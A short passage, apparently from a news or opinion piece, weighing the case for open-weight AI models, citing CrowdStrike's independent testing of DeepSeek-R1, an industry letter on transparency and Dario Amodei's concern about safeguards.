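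The best argument for open weights is that they don't require anyone to trust the developer's future conduct. CrowdStrike could test DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's help because it could run the model itself. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that open models "increase transparency, and allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated". But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier. He was writing mainly about misuse, where the danger comes from users who remove a model's safeguards. For a customer who fears the developer, the companies' argument is stronger, provided somebody examines the weights and the customer limits what the model can do.
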